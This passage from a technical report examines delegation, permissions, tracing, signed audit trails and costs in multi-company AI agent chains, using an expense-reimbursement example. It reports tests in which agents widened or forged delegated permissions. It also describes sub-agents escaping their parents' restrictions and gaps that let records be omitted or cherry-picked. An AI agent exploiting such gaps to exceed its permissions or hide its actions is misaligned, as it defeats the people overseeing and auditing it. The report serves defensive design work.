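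The successful attack added permission to approve reimbursements to the permissions the patient's agent had granted the hospital's agent. C2 checks that the right agents appear in the right order, but it doesn't compare their permissions. Donno and colleagues tested the path check alone, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could have broken through the whole system. It does show that a correct list of agents doesn't establish whether each agent received fewer permissions than the one before.

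A separate test with a dishonest hospital agent showed the other gap. All components that create or check the record of the original permission share one secret key. The hospital's agent used that key to produce a new valid record with the maximum raised from €120 to €9,000, and it signed its request properly. Every check passed, including the insurer's own. In the travel reimbursement, the expense agent could raise the €1,500 limit in the same way if it held such a key.

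Donno and colleagues leave both gaps open. They suggest keeping the originator's own signature throughout the chain, having every agent sign its delegation, or using tokens whose permissions holders can only narrow. They did not test AIP, which combines these ideas. They also used a path that was fixed and known to all parties beforehand, so they did not have to handle an agent that chooses its sub-agents during the run.

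### Limiting depth through permissions

No single company's harness can limit the depth of the whole chain, but a maximum depth written into the permission can apply across companies. AIP's default maximum of three delegations would be just enough for the reimbursement: one to the expense agent, one to a receipt agent and one to a fraud-check agent. A service rejects any token with a fourth delegation.

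*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) calls the same idea "depth-bounded delegation" and uses a number *K* for how many more times a permission may be passed on. An agent that receives a permission with *K* = 0 must do the work itself, while one with *K* = 1 may delegate once. The employer could give its assistant *K* = 3, and the expense agent could give the payment agent *K* = 0, since no agent below the payment agent should be able to reach the bank. Depth-bounded delegation is one of six types in the paper. The others are full delegation, delegation limited to certain resources or actions, delegation that depends on a condition, delegation for a limited time, and delegation that needs several people to agree.

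A central system can store a graph of who has delegated to whom and check it for every action, instead of putting the permission in a token. An agent gets access only if, at that moment, an unbroken chain of delegation leads to it from a person who has the access herself and the agent has an active session in the right area, such as the folder for this claim. If the employer removes one link, every agent below it immediately loses the access that depended on that link. With tokens, the employer would have to wait for them to expire.

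Ibrahim and Li prove that no agent can gain access without such a chain and session, provided every access goes through the check. In their largest test, with about 786,000 stored relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. The average check took 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, because some checks were much slower.

The depth limit is less developed. They describe how to build it by storing one relation for agents that a person has authorised directly, another for agents one handover further down, and so on up to *K*. But they leave it out of the core model, and their chains had at most two handovers after the first agent. The design also assumes a central system that all parties trust. The supplier could run one for its five agents, but the four organisations in the reimbursement have no obvious candidate to run theirs.

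Neither approach can count an agent that runs on other credentials. If a fraud-check agent sends the receipts to another agent under the vendor's own account, it adds no block to the employer's token and no link to the employer's graph. It can also be hard to determine whether one permission is narrower than another. Software can easily check that €500 is less than €1,500, but "check for forgery" may or may not be part of "process the claim". Ibrahim and Li leave that ordering to whoever writes the policy, so companies that delegate to each other's agents need a shared vocabulary.

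### Restrictions that stay behind inside a product

Even within one harness, restrictions don't always reach the sub-agents. In Claude Code, a developer can list the types of sub-agent that an agent may start. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies this list when the agent runs as the main session but ignores it when the agent runs as a sub-agent. The agent can then start any available type until it reaches the depth limit. For example, the supplier might restrict its expense agent to receipt-checking sub-agents and find that the restriction works when it tests the agent as the main session, but the restriction would no longer apply when another agent started the expense agent. To prevent this, the developer can withhold the tool for starting sub-agents altogether.

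Permission modes, which determine when Claude Code asks the user before acting, have a similar weakness.

| Mode of the main session | What happens to the sub-agent's own mode |
|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or `auto` | Claude Code ignores it and uses the main session's mode |
| `plan` | The sub-agent stays in plan mode |
| `default` or `dontAsk` | Claude Code applies it in most cases, but not if it is `bypassPermissions` |

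If the user runs the main session in `acceptEdits`, a sub-agent edits files without asking, even if its developer set it to ask before every change. A sub-agent can also have more freedom than its parent. If it is set to `acceptEdits`, it edits files without asking even when the main session asks first. If a user answers a background sub-agent's request by granting permission for the rest of the session, that permission also applies to the main conversation.

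For a firm restriction, a deny rule in the settings is more dependable than the sub-agent's definition. A rule against `git push`, for example, applies to both the main conversation and its sub-agents.

In OpenClaw, each agent can have its own credentials, but the software adds the shared ones as a fallback and doesn't yet support full isolation. If the supplier stored the bank key among the shared credentials, every receipt agent could use it, even if the supplier had set up the agents' own logins carefully. The key has to be in the payment agent's own credentials or, better, in a separate payment service.

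OpenClaw's sub-agents also keep a copy of the rules for which tools a particular sender may use. If an administrator tightens those rules while a sub-agent is running, the sub-agent may continue under the old ones, although general restrictions still apply. An operator who withdraws someone's access should therefore also stop any sub-agents already working for that person.

### One gateway or a check at every service

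A company can check permissions at a gateway through which all calls pass, or build a check into every service. Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through* reports a talk by Michael Schwartz, chief executive of the identity company Gluu. He argues that relying on a single gateway means trusting all traffic behind it, and that each service needs its own policy engine, a program that allows or refuses requests. Schwartz has a commercial interest in more such checks, but the example supports his point. One call to `process_expenses` passes through the employer's gateway, but the payment does not. The expense agent's call to the payment agent wouldn't pass through a gateway at the supplier either, because it is a function call inside one program.

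Surapani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They want permission decided at the moment of every tool call, because only then are the agent, the action, the amount and the circumstances all known. By that argument, the payment has to be checked at the bank, the last place where anyone can stop it.

Checks at every service have their own drawbacks. Someone has to keep the rules consistent, and Schwartz acknowledges that the checks produce more decision logs than people can use without better tools. Each service also has information about only its own part of a run. If an agent made the two payments of €920 through different banks, neither bank could detect that the total exceeded €1,500, but a gateway that handled both payments could.

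Combining the two makes sense for the reimbursement. The supplier's gateway can control which outside companies its agents contact and keep a running total for each claim. The bank can check the payee, the amount and the claim number against the token. The employer's rule then holds even if the model in between applies it incorrectly, as long as the token contains the rule and the bank refuses orders without a token.

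### What was settled by late 2026

Token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests are published standards. Most of the newer proposals for agents are Internet-Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after about six months unless renewed.

One of them, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has gone further in the IETF process. It explains how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. WIMSE, the IETF's working group on identity for software systems, had adopted the draft by September. Adoption means that the group will develop the text, not that the IETF has approved it.

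Several drafts address the weaknesses of the nested claim. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to disclose and verify a chain. Some reveal only part of the chain, which would suit a supplier that doesn't want the bank to know all its subcontractors. A related IETF draft (2026) refers to MCP and A2A by name. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent form of the claim for different kinds of token.

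| Work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Standard since 2020; inner actors for information only |
| MCP's ban on forwarding tokens | In force in the July 2026 revision, though authorisation itself is optional |
| Token exchange on a user's behalf in MCP | Open request in May 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by a working group; a new draft, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, has replaced it |
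| Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft; expires on 17 December 2026 unless renewed |
| Related draft on actor chains | Expiry date of 27 October 2026 unless renewed |
| McGuinness | Individual draft; expiry date of 1 November 2026 unless renewed |
| AIP | Individual draft from March 2026, with open-source software |

A builder should check for a newer version before using any of the drafts. The supplier can already use token exchange among its own five agents, because it can run the authorisation server that all of them trust. For the payment order, the supplier and the bank have to agree between themselves which fields the token contains. They also have to agree that the bank will refuse an order if the amount or the claim number is missing.

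## Recording who did what at every level

A token can limit the payment agent to one payment of at most €1,500, but it doesn't record what the agent did. To answer an auditor, the employer has to match entries in its own log with the resulting entries in the supplier's and the vendor's logs. Distributed tracing supplies the identifiers for this. However, each company can still edit or delete its own entries, so a dispute over money may also require signed records.

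### How a trace connects separate systems

A span records one operation, such as a model call or a call to another agent, including when it started and ended and whether it succeeded. A trace is the set of spans from one request. Each span contains the trace's identifier, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span for the operation that caused it. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the tree of operations even if the spans arrive out of order.

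Systems on different machines have to send the identifiers along with the request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2019) defines standard HTTP headers for this purpose. The W3C, the consortium that develops web standards, has since adopted it as a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard. According to http.dev's *Traceparent*, every service in a chain does the same three things:

1. It reads the trace ID and the caller's span ID from the incoming request.
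2. It records a span of its own under the same trace ID, with the caller's span as the parent.
3. When it calls another service, it sends the same trace ID but replaces the caller's span ID with its own.

The header that carries the identifiers has the name `traceparent`. This value comes from Dapr's *W3C trace context overview*; Dapr is open-source software for connecting services:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
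```

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace ID | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | The whole request; 16 bytes, the same at every level |
| Parent ID | `b7ad6b7169203331` | The caller's span; 8 bytes, different for every call |
| Flags | `01` | "Sampled": the caller has marked this trace for recording |

HexDocs' *Otel.Propagator.TextMap.TraceContext*, the documentation of one implementation, adds that neither ID may consist only of zeros.

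The value has no field for depth or company name, so a fraud-check agent at level 3 receives a value that looks just like the one the expense agent received at level 1. To find out how deep a run went, someone has to collect the spans and count the levels. Each company sends its spans to a store it chooses, not through the header, and the shared trace ID only makes it possible to combine them later.

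### What MCP fixed in July 2026

MCP also connects programs on the same machine, where there are no HTTP headers, so the trace identifiers travel inside the request, in a metadata field named `_meta`. The July 2026 revision documents three names for them. `traceparent` holds the value above, `tracestate` holds extra data for particular tracing products, and `baggage` holds labels that the application chooses, such as a claim number. The assistant's call would then look like this:

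```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "process_expenses",
            "arguments": {"trip": "Lisbon, September"},
            "_meta": {"traceparent":
              "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01"}}}
```

Several implementations, including MCP's own C# software, already used these names. But keys in `_meta` normally need a prefix, so some developers might have written `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` instead. A server looking for `traceparent` would not find that key, and the trace would end there. To prevent this, the revision exempts the three names from the prefix rule.

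The Model Context Protocol (MCP) changelog lists this change as minor. The change specifies the format of the keys a client sends but does not require a server to read them or pass them on. Under MCP, if every component does both, a trace should follow a tool call from the application through the client and the server to whatever the server calls next, and appear as a single tree. When a server stops to ask a question, MCP needs two requests, and a shared trace ID can connect them if the client keeps the ID when it repeats the call.

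The other handovers in the reimbursement pass the value differently. An A2A request over HTTP can use the ordinary header. Inside the supplier's harness, the tracing software can keep track of the current span itself. An agent that runs as a separate program can receive the value through its environment. According to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, Claude Code passes the value to every shell command it runs, so a program that an agent starts this way can add its spans to the same trace. Claude Code uses an incoming value when it runs through the Agent SDK or in non-interactive mode, but ignores it in interactive sessions.

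### What OpenTelemetry records about agents

Spans from several companies can be searched together only if the companies use the same names. OpenTelemetry, the monitoring standard that MCP recommends in place of its own logging, publishes naming conventions in *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. They cover creating an agent, calling an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. A call to the first receipt agent might appear as `invoke_agent receipt_agent_1`.

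According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.39 of the conventions added names for MCP, and version 1.41 divided calls to agents into "client" and "internal" ones. The supplier's call to a receipt agent is internal because both run in the same program, while the receipt agent's call to the fraud-check vendor is a client call. An auditor can therefore search a trace for client calls to find where work left the program. Versions 1.38 to 1.41 also added details of tool calls and counts of cached and reasoning tokens.

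OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions still have the status "Development". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, which had no official release as of 21 August. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system`, the field for the model's provider, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry advises that software written for version 1.36 or earlier keep the old names by default and offer the new ones as an option. If the supplier's older software still uses the old name, the employer's search for the new one will miss every span from the supplier. The two companies should agree on a version and store it with the spans.

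### One trace, and then four

Suppose that the employer, the supplier and the vendor all pass the identifiers on and send their spans to a store that the employer can read. Without the model calls, one claim looks like this:

```
assistant                              employer
└─ call: process_expenses              employer
   └─ expense agent                    supplier
      ├─ receipt agent 1               supplier
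      │  └─ call: fraud check          supplier
      │     └─ fraud-check agent 1     vendor
      ├─ receipt agent 2               supplier
      │  └─ call: fraud check          supplier
      │     └─ fraud-check agent 2     vendor
      ├─ receipt agent 3               supplier
      │  └─ call: fraud check          supplier
      │     └─ fraud-check agent 3     vendor
      └─ payment agent                 supplier
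         └─ call: bank payment tool    supplier
```

Now suppose an update at the vendor removes the code that reads the `traceparent` header. Software that receives a request without a trace ID commonly creates a new one, as Dapr does. Each fraud check becomes the start of a separate trace, and the employer's record shrinks to this:

```
assistant                              OK
└─ call: process_expenses              OK
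   └─ expense agent                    OK
      ├─ receipt agent 1               OK
      │  └─ call: fraud check          OK
      ├─ receipt agent 2               OK
      │  └─ call: fraud check          OK
      ├─ receipt agent 3               OK
      │  └─ call: fraud check          OK
      └─ payment agent                 OK
         └─ call: bank payment tool    OK
```

Three of the nine agents are missing from the trace. This triggers no alert, because the supplier's spans correctly record the three requests it sent and the three replies it received. An auditor may notice that a fraud check took nine seconds and has no spans below it, but a slow ordinary program would look the same.

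The vendor's spans still exist in its own store, under three trace IDs that nobody else knows. If the supplier and the vendor both recorded the A2A task IDs, the supplier can use them to request the missing traces. If the vendor answered with a plain message, there is no task ID to use. If the supplier had also started a new trace, the employer's trace would show only one agent and one successful call.

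A vendor may deliberately start a new trace instead of continuing a customer's, because a customer who can set the "sampled" flag has some influence over what the vendor records and pays to store. The vendor can still save the incoming trace ID as an ordinary field in its own trace, which would let the two companies match their records on request.

### Other places where the record breaks

| Where the record breaks | Sign | Precaution |
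|---|---|---|
| Between companies | A call to a remote agent has no spans below it | Pass the trace ID on, and store the task ID on both sides |
| At an opaque agent | The agent appears as one long span with no model or tool calls inside | Agree in the contract which operations it will report |
| Sampling | The bank has a payment for which there is no trace | Record every run that can spend money |
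| Missing content | A span has a tool name and a duration but no amount or payee | Store the arguments that matter |
| Work that outlives its parent | A span ends well after its parent, or its parent isn't in the store | Wait for all sub-agents before reporting |
| Messages outside the parent-child tree | A finished agent runs again without a new task from its parent | Log each message with the IDs of sender and recipient |
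| Deletion | The spans remain but older transcripts are gone | Copy transcripts to longer storage |

Companies often record only a sample of their traces to save storage. If each of the three companies independently kept one trace in ten, they would have a complete record of only one claim in a thousand between them (0.1³ = 0.001). If they all followed the "sampled" flag that the employer sets, they would have complete records of one claim in ten and nothing on the rest. Either method is acceptable for measuring speed, but an auditor needs a complete record of whichever claim is disputed.

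A complete tree can still omit what the agents read and wrote. Claude Code's telemetry is off by default, and when a developer turns it on, it records durations, model names, tool names and usually token counts, but not content. Separate settings add prompts, tool arguments, and full inputs and outputs, which Claude Code cuts off at 60 KB. Unless the developer also enables these, the supplier's trace could show that `pay_claim` succeeded in 1.2 seconds but not that it paid €1,840.

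It also may not show which person made the request. Claude Code labels each event with the credential that the service uses to reach Anthropic. If the employer's assistant ran on the Agent SDK and served a thousand employees, all their events would carry the same credential. To tell them apart, the developer has to add an employee identifier to each run.

A sub-agent can also keep working after its parent has reported. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs through the Agent SDK or in non-interactive mode, a sub-agent may finish before another that it started in the background, and the late result then goes to the main conversation. If the supplier built its receipt agents this way, one could report "four receipts processed" while a check it had started was still running, and the check's result would bypass that agent. A span that ends long after its parent span shows that this has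 happened, but a gap of a few milliseconds between spans from different companies may just come from differences in their clocks.

Usually, though, a parent span is missing because someone killed the process before it exported the span. Tracing software normally exports a span only after the operation has ended, so the store may contain a finished tool call but not the span for the agent that made it. Finished spans can be lost too, because Claude Code exports traces every five seconds by default and anything still waiting is lost when the process is killed.

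A tree gives each span one parent, which doesn't fit agents that write to each other. Named agents in Claude Code can exchange messages even if neither started the other, and a message can restart an agent that had finished. In an interactive terminal session, the restarted agent reports to the sub-agent whose message restarted it, which may not be the one that first started it. One receipt agent could tell another that a taxi receipt is a duplicate, and the second would remove the amount from its list for a reason that isn't in its original task. Logs of such messages should identify agents by ID, because a newer agent can take over an old name.

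The fullest record of a sub-agent in Claude Code is its transcript, which contains every tool call and result. Each agent's transcript is a separate file, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default. If the employee travels in September and the auditor reviews her claim in January, the auditor may have the trace but not the transcripts that would explain it. The operator can lengthen the period with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting, but should do so before the first claim, because changing it later won't restore deleted transcripts.

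### Why companies share less than they could

The supplier could close many of these gaps by giving the employer everything it records, but that would expose personal details, since receipts show where the employee slept, when she travelled and what she ate. The most complete setting in Claude Code's telemetry exports each request to the model with the whole conversation so far, so a single log entry can contain the entire claim. Anthropic advises leaving the content settings off unless the system that stores the telemetry is approved to hold such data.

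Model Context Protocol warns that trace context may include IDs that connect a person's activity across systems. The `baggage` field is especially risky because software may pass it on to every downstream system. If the employer puts the employee's name there, the fraud-check vendor may receive the name even though it needs only the receipts.

The vendor also wants to protect its prompts and its choice of tests, which are what it sells. A forger who obtained them could learn which flaws the vendor looks for. The number of sub-agents and model calls would let a customer estimate the vendor's costs. Xiong and colleagues argue that production use of A2A requires richer telemetry and audit trails than the protocol guarantees. The companies have to provide for the rest in their contract.

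A vendor can share the structure of a run while withholding its content. The vendor would report that an agent ran, when, on which model and with what verdict, along with a hash of the full record. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text changes the code. If a dispute arises, the vendor discloses the record and everyone can check that it matches the hash.

A plain hash doesn't protect a short value, though. There are only a million amounts below €10,000, counted in cents, so a computer can hash them all within seconds and find the match. The vendor has to add a long random number to the value before hashing it and keep that number secret until it discloses the record.

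### From a log to evidence

Whoever keeps the records described so far can also change them. Racioppi (2026), who proposes *Mandato*, a system for controlling and recording agents' tool calls, calls ordinary application logs mutable, unsigned and incomplete, and considers them nearly worthless in a dispute. That judgement is fair when the supplier's own log is the only evidence that the supplier followed the €1,500 rule, but it is too harsh when an engineer is looking for a fault and has no reason to suspect the log.

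A hash chain makes changes visible. Each record *r* gets a hash *h* that also covers the hash before it:

*h*₁ = H(*h*₀ ‖ *r*₁)

*h*₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *r*₂)

*h*₃ = H(*h*₂ ‖ *r*₃)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two parts into one input. If the supplier changes *r*₁, all three hashes change. But the supplier keeps the whole chain and could compute new hashes from the altered record onwards. To prevent this, someone outside has to hold one of the original hashes. In Racioppi's design, an independent timestamping service regularly signs a checkpoint of the log. If anyone then rewrites the earlier records, the log will no longer match the checkpoint.

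Before the next checkpoint, the operator can still leave a record out. With hourly checkpoints on the hour, the supplier could remove the record of a payment made at 10:05 until 11:00 without contradicting any checkpoint. Racioppi acknowledges this and proposes shorter intervals or a second signer.

### Signing outputs and handovers

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes signed evidence for agents that work for different companies. After an incident, this evidence shows which company released the exact output and whether the calling company agreed to that particular handover.

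Before releasing the agent's output, the software that runs the agent hashes the text and signs a record containing the hash, the company, the agent, the time, the parent record and the number of levels above the agent. The model never holds the signing key, so instructions hidden in a receipt cannot make it sign a false record directly. To check a fraud verdict, the employer hashes the text it received, compares the result with the signed hash and verifies the signature with the vendor's public key, which must be in a list of approved companies.

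Liu and Yu compare three designs for recording handovers between companies. In a signed linked list, each record includes a hash of its parent's record, and only the called company signs. A variant replaces that hash with one covering the whole chain so far. In the third, which they call a co-signed DAG (directed acyclic graph, a network of links without loops), both companies sign every handover.

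Someone who stole the vendor's key could record a fraud check that never happened and claim that the supplier had ordered it, since the supplier's record may be visible to others and anyone who sees it can compute its hash. The first two designs would accept this false record, but the co-signed design would reject it because the supplier's signature is missing.

| Whose key the attacker has | What the attacker tries | One signature per handover | Two signatures |
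|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's | Attach an invented fraud check to the supplier's record | Accepted | Rejected |
| The supplier's | Change the supplier's record after a fraud check has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| The supplier's | Rewrite the end of a chain that runs only inside the supplier | Accepted | Accepted |
| The supplier's and the vendor's | Invent a handover between the two | Accepted | Accepted |

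In the reimbursement, the four handovers between companies would need two signatures each. The supplier could sign the other four alone.

The calling company must be online to give the second signature, and if it refuses or answers too late, the handover fails. Both companies sign a record containing the hash of the called agent's output, so they can sign only once that output exists. By the time the employer refused to sign the expense agent's record, the payment might already have gone through. The signature is evidence of an agreed handover, but permission to pay still has to come from a token that the bank checks beforehand.

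Liu and Yu tested their verifier with 27,000 deliberately damaged chains. Each had an invented record, a missing middle, a part from another chain, a changed ancestor or more sub-agents than allowed. The verifier rejected all of them. Liu and Yu treat this as a check that the software follows its rules, not as a measure of security. That is the right reading because they chose the forms of damage themselves.

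They also ran a live workflow on one computer. One agent found another through its A2A agent card and gave it a task. The second agent called a tool over MCP and wrote an answer with a local model. All 30 tasks with two signatures passed verification. They took 813.1 milliseconds on average, compared with 770.8 without evidence. The simpler linked list took longer than either, at 826.2, so chance probably explains much of the difference between these averages. The direct measurements are more informative. Issuing the evidence took 11.6 milliseconds and checking it took 16.7, while the model took 681.3 to write its answer.

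In a separate test on three cloud servers, all 1,000 valid chains passed, and the system rejected a repeated record, an unknown company and a withdrawn key. The servers had no encrypted connections or separate key-management service, both of which a real deployment would add.

The same researchers controlled all the "companies" in these tests. The design also assumes that each company's software honestly signs what it releases. A dishonest supplier can sign a false total, and the record will then show only that the total came from that supplier.

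### Recording the human decision, or every decision at a gateway

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) starts the record with the person at the top of the hierarchy. When the employee submits her claim, the employer issues a token that records who she is, what she allowed and, optionally, her request in her own words. Each agent then adds a "hop", a signed entry with its name, the time and a short summary of what it is about to do. The signature covers the original permission and all earlier hops, so nobody without the signing key can remove or rearrange them. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can verify the chain offline.

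In version 0.1, however, every hop is signed with the same key, which belongs to the issuer, here the employer. The signature on a hop attributed to the vendor's fraud-check agent therefore shows that the employer's key was used, but doesn't prove that the agent made the hop. Dalugoda plans separate keys for a later version. An agent can also write a misleading summary, such as "checking four receipts" when it does something else, and the signature will still be valid.

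The verification procedure suits a running system better than an audit. It checks the token's expiry, 24 hours by default, against the current time and its session against the current one. It would reject a genuine token if applied literally to last week's claim. An auditor would have to check the signatures on their own and compare the expiry with the time of the action. The token may also count as personal data, and removing the employee's name from it invalidates the original signature. Dalugoda therefore recommends an identifier that only the issuer can connect to a person.

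Mandato is a gateway that sits between agents and MCP servers rather than travelling down the chain of agents. It compares each call with a signed permission and logs the decision in the hash chain described above. The log covers both permitted and refused calls, and includes the version of the permission that applied and the result of each test, so an auditor can see why the gateway stopped a payment of €1,840. The log can store sensitive arguments as hashes.

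Racioppi argues that the log is complete because the servers accept connections only from the gateway, but this holds only for MCP calls. At the supplier, such a gateway would record the payment order if the bank offers its tool over MCP. It would miss the four handovers inside the supplier's program and the three A2A calls to the vendor. The design also covers only one organisation's permissions so far, and Racioppi has published a plan for testing it but no results.

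| Design | Who signs | What the record establishes | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Yu | Both companies at each handover between them | Which company released an output, and that the caller agreed to the handover | Damaged chains, a live workflow and cloud servers |
| HDP | The issuer, for every hop | What a person authorised, and the sequence of hops that the issuer's key recorded | None reported |
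| Mandato | The person or organisation that grants permission, and an outside service for checkpoints | Which MCP calls the gateway allowed or refused, and why | Planned |

Few products had taken even the first step by 2025. Dalugoda cites a survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with the right key signed exactly this text, and that nobody has changed it since. If the signed record includes the hash of an earlier record, the signature also proves that the earlier record existed first. To prove the date to an outsider, the companies need a timestamp from someone independent.

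The record helps the employer establish that a wrong fraud verdict came from the vendor and that nobody altered it on its way up the hierarchy. It doesn't show that the action was sensible, since a wrong verdict can have a valid signature.

A signature also doesn't show that the presented records are complete. Liu and Yu's verifier counts the levels in a chain and rejects one that is too short, which protects a single path from the root to the lowest agent, but it doesn't count the other paths. Suppose the vendor first returns "suspicious" for the hotel bill, the receipt agent asks again, and the second answer is "no sign of forgery". The supplier could show the employer only the second chain, which would have all its levels and valid signatures.

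The employer would notice the missing verdict if the vendor signed a sequential number with each answer, but Liu and Yu haven't implemented this. Until a product does, the employer can ask the vendor directly how many checks it ran for claim 4711 and compare that count with the number of verdicts received from the supplier.

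## Working out what a nested run costs and who pays

The vendor pays a model provider for each fraud check on claim 4711 and charges the supplier, which charges the employer. None of the three can work out the cost of the whole claim from its own bills.

### What goes on the bill

Model providers charge by the token. Input (the text a model reads) usually costs less than output (the text it writes, including hidden reasoning). Input that the provider has recently processed and stored, called cached input, is cheaper still. Tools can have their own fees, such as the bank's charge for a payment, and the operator of a remote agent may charge a fixed price per task.

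Most tokens are input, because a model has no memory between calls and the harness resends the whole history at every turn. In a pilot from *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. The ratio varies widely, and the survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites measurements of only two or three input tokens per output token in teams of agents.

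The same number of tokens can therefore cost different amounts. Suppose a provider charges €2 per million input tokens, €0.20 per million cached input tokens and €10 per million output tokens (these prices are invented). The table shows three agents that each use 40,000 tokens.

| New input | Cached input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 0 | 4,000 | €0.11 |
| 6,000 | 30,000 | 4,000 | €0.06 |
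| 30,000 | 0 | 10,000 | €0.16 |

Ordinary caching only works when two requests begin with the same text. If the beginnings differ, each agent has to reprocess any shared content that follows, as *Spine* (2026) notes. If all three receipt agents need the travel policy, the supplier should put the policy first and each agent's receipts after it. For the same reason, the July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol recommends that servers always list their tools in the same order.

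### Why nesting adds tokens, and when it saves them

Every new agent reads its own instructions, its tool definitions and its brief before it starts work. Its parent then reads the report. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) measured 2,546 delegations in production records of coding agents. The average brief had 2,640 characters and the average response 5,054, so each delegation added about 7,700 characters on average.

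In a deeper hierarchy, the companies pay for the same information several times. A fraud verdict is output for the fraud-check agent and input for the receipt agent, which writes it into a report that the expense agent reads. Each agent also rereads the verdict on every later turn.

Splitting the work between agents can still save tokens, because a single agent's history keeps growing. In 6,567 production sessions analysed by He, input tokens rose with the number of rounds to the power of 1.39, so a session with twice as many rounds used about 2.6 times as many input tokens. If that relationship held within one task, two agents that each did half the rounds would use 24% fewer input tokens than one agent, not counting the tokens used for delegation.

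Whether the saving is worth it depends on how much information the summaries lose. In a model by He that includes this loss, one level of sub-agents does better than a single agent at equal cost only when a task has more than about 400 separate findings. The median session had 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in OpenAI's Codex, and no session had a sub-agent that started another. The threshold is rough, since the model leaves out output tokens and uses the same rate of information loss at every level, but a claim with 12 receipts is so far below it that saving tokens is a poor reason to split the claim.

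### The reimbursement in tokens and euros

If each of the nine agents uses 40,000 tokens, the claim uses 360,000. The assistant's record covers 40,000 of them, or 11%. The next table uses the first agent's cost of €0.11 and adds invented charges between the companies.

| Company | Agents | Tokens | Share of tokens | Pays for models | Pays to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 1 | 40,000 | 11% | €0.11 | €4.00 to the supplier |
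| Supplier | 5 | 200,000 | 56% | €0.56 | €1.50 to the vendor and €0.20 to the bank |
| Fraud-check vendor | 3 | 120,000 | 33% | €0.34 | Nothing |

The claim costs the employer €4.11, which is its own model bill plus the supplier's €4.00 charge. Model use across all three companies costs €1.01. Adding up what the three companies spend gives €6.71, which is too high because part of the €4.00 pays the supplier's costs, including the vendor's fee. Measuring how much computing the claim used requires token counts from all three companies.

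The supplier can at least count its own 200,000 tokens. If it builds on Claude Code's Agent SDK, Anthropic's telemetry counts tokens and cost. Its traces also place each sub-agent's model calls under the parent's tool call, so the supplier can add up the cost of a branch. If the supplier labels every run with the claim number, it can divide the provider's invoice among claims.

These counts can be too low. A failed or aborted request may have no token count in the trace. A killed process can also lose the counts recorded since its last export, up to 60 seconds' worth at the default interval. The supplier should compare its totals with the provider's invoice.

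### How retries multiply

Suppose each caller may try a handover three times. If the fraud-check service is down, a receipt agent calls it three times and reports a failure. The expense agent then tries that receipt agent twice more, which makes nine calls to the fraud check. The assistant tries the expense agent twice more, which makes 27:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

There are three fraud-check agents, so the vendor could receive 81 requests for one claim. The assistant would run once, the expense agent 3 times, the receipt agents 27 times and the fraud-check agents 81 times. If every run used 40,000 tokens before failing, these 112 runs would use almost 4.5 million tokens, over 12 times the normal amount, without getting the employee reimbursed.

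Retries cost much less when failures are occasional and unrelated than during a lasting outage, when retries are also least likely to help. If one attempt in ten fails at random at each handover, the average number of attempts per handover is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11. The lowest task then runs about 1.4 times on average (1.11³ ≈ 1.37).

The supplier can prevent the multiplication by allowing retries only at the handover where the failure occurred. After the third failed fraud check, the receipt agent returns an error marked as final, and the harnesses above it do not repeat the call. Similarly, when too many sub-agents are running, Claude Code gives the model an error message with an instruction not to retry.

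Resuming a run is usually cheaper than restarting it. A resumed sub-agent in Claude Code keeps its history and can still use its cached input. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic describes restarts as expensive and says it built the system to resume from where an error occurred.

### What measurements found

The same account, from June 2025, includes an early public measurement of how many more tokens extra agents use. Agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Multi-agent systems therefore used slightly less than four times as many tokens as single agents, although the two groups probably had different tasks.

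The extra token use was partly deliberate, since token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. But early versions wasted tokens, for instance by starting 50 sub-agents for a simple query. Anthropic added rules to the prompts: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

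Measurements from 2026 vary far more. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran six multi-agent workflows and a single agent with the same model and tools. Three of the workflows used less than half as many tokens as the single agent but were less accurate. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) compares ways of making predictions from clinical notes, and *SensingAgents* (2026) tests a team of agents that identifies a person's activity from motion sensors.

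| Study | Task and models | Tokens compared with a single agent | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Ten benchmarks, GPT-4.1 | 0.33 to 4.34 times | One workflow of six was more accurate overall, by 3 points, at 1.27 times the tokens |
| Yang and Shi | Simulated customer service, smaller models from three families | 5.5 times the median, with no budget limit | At best equal |
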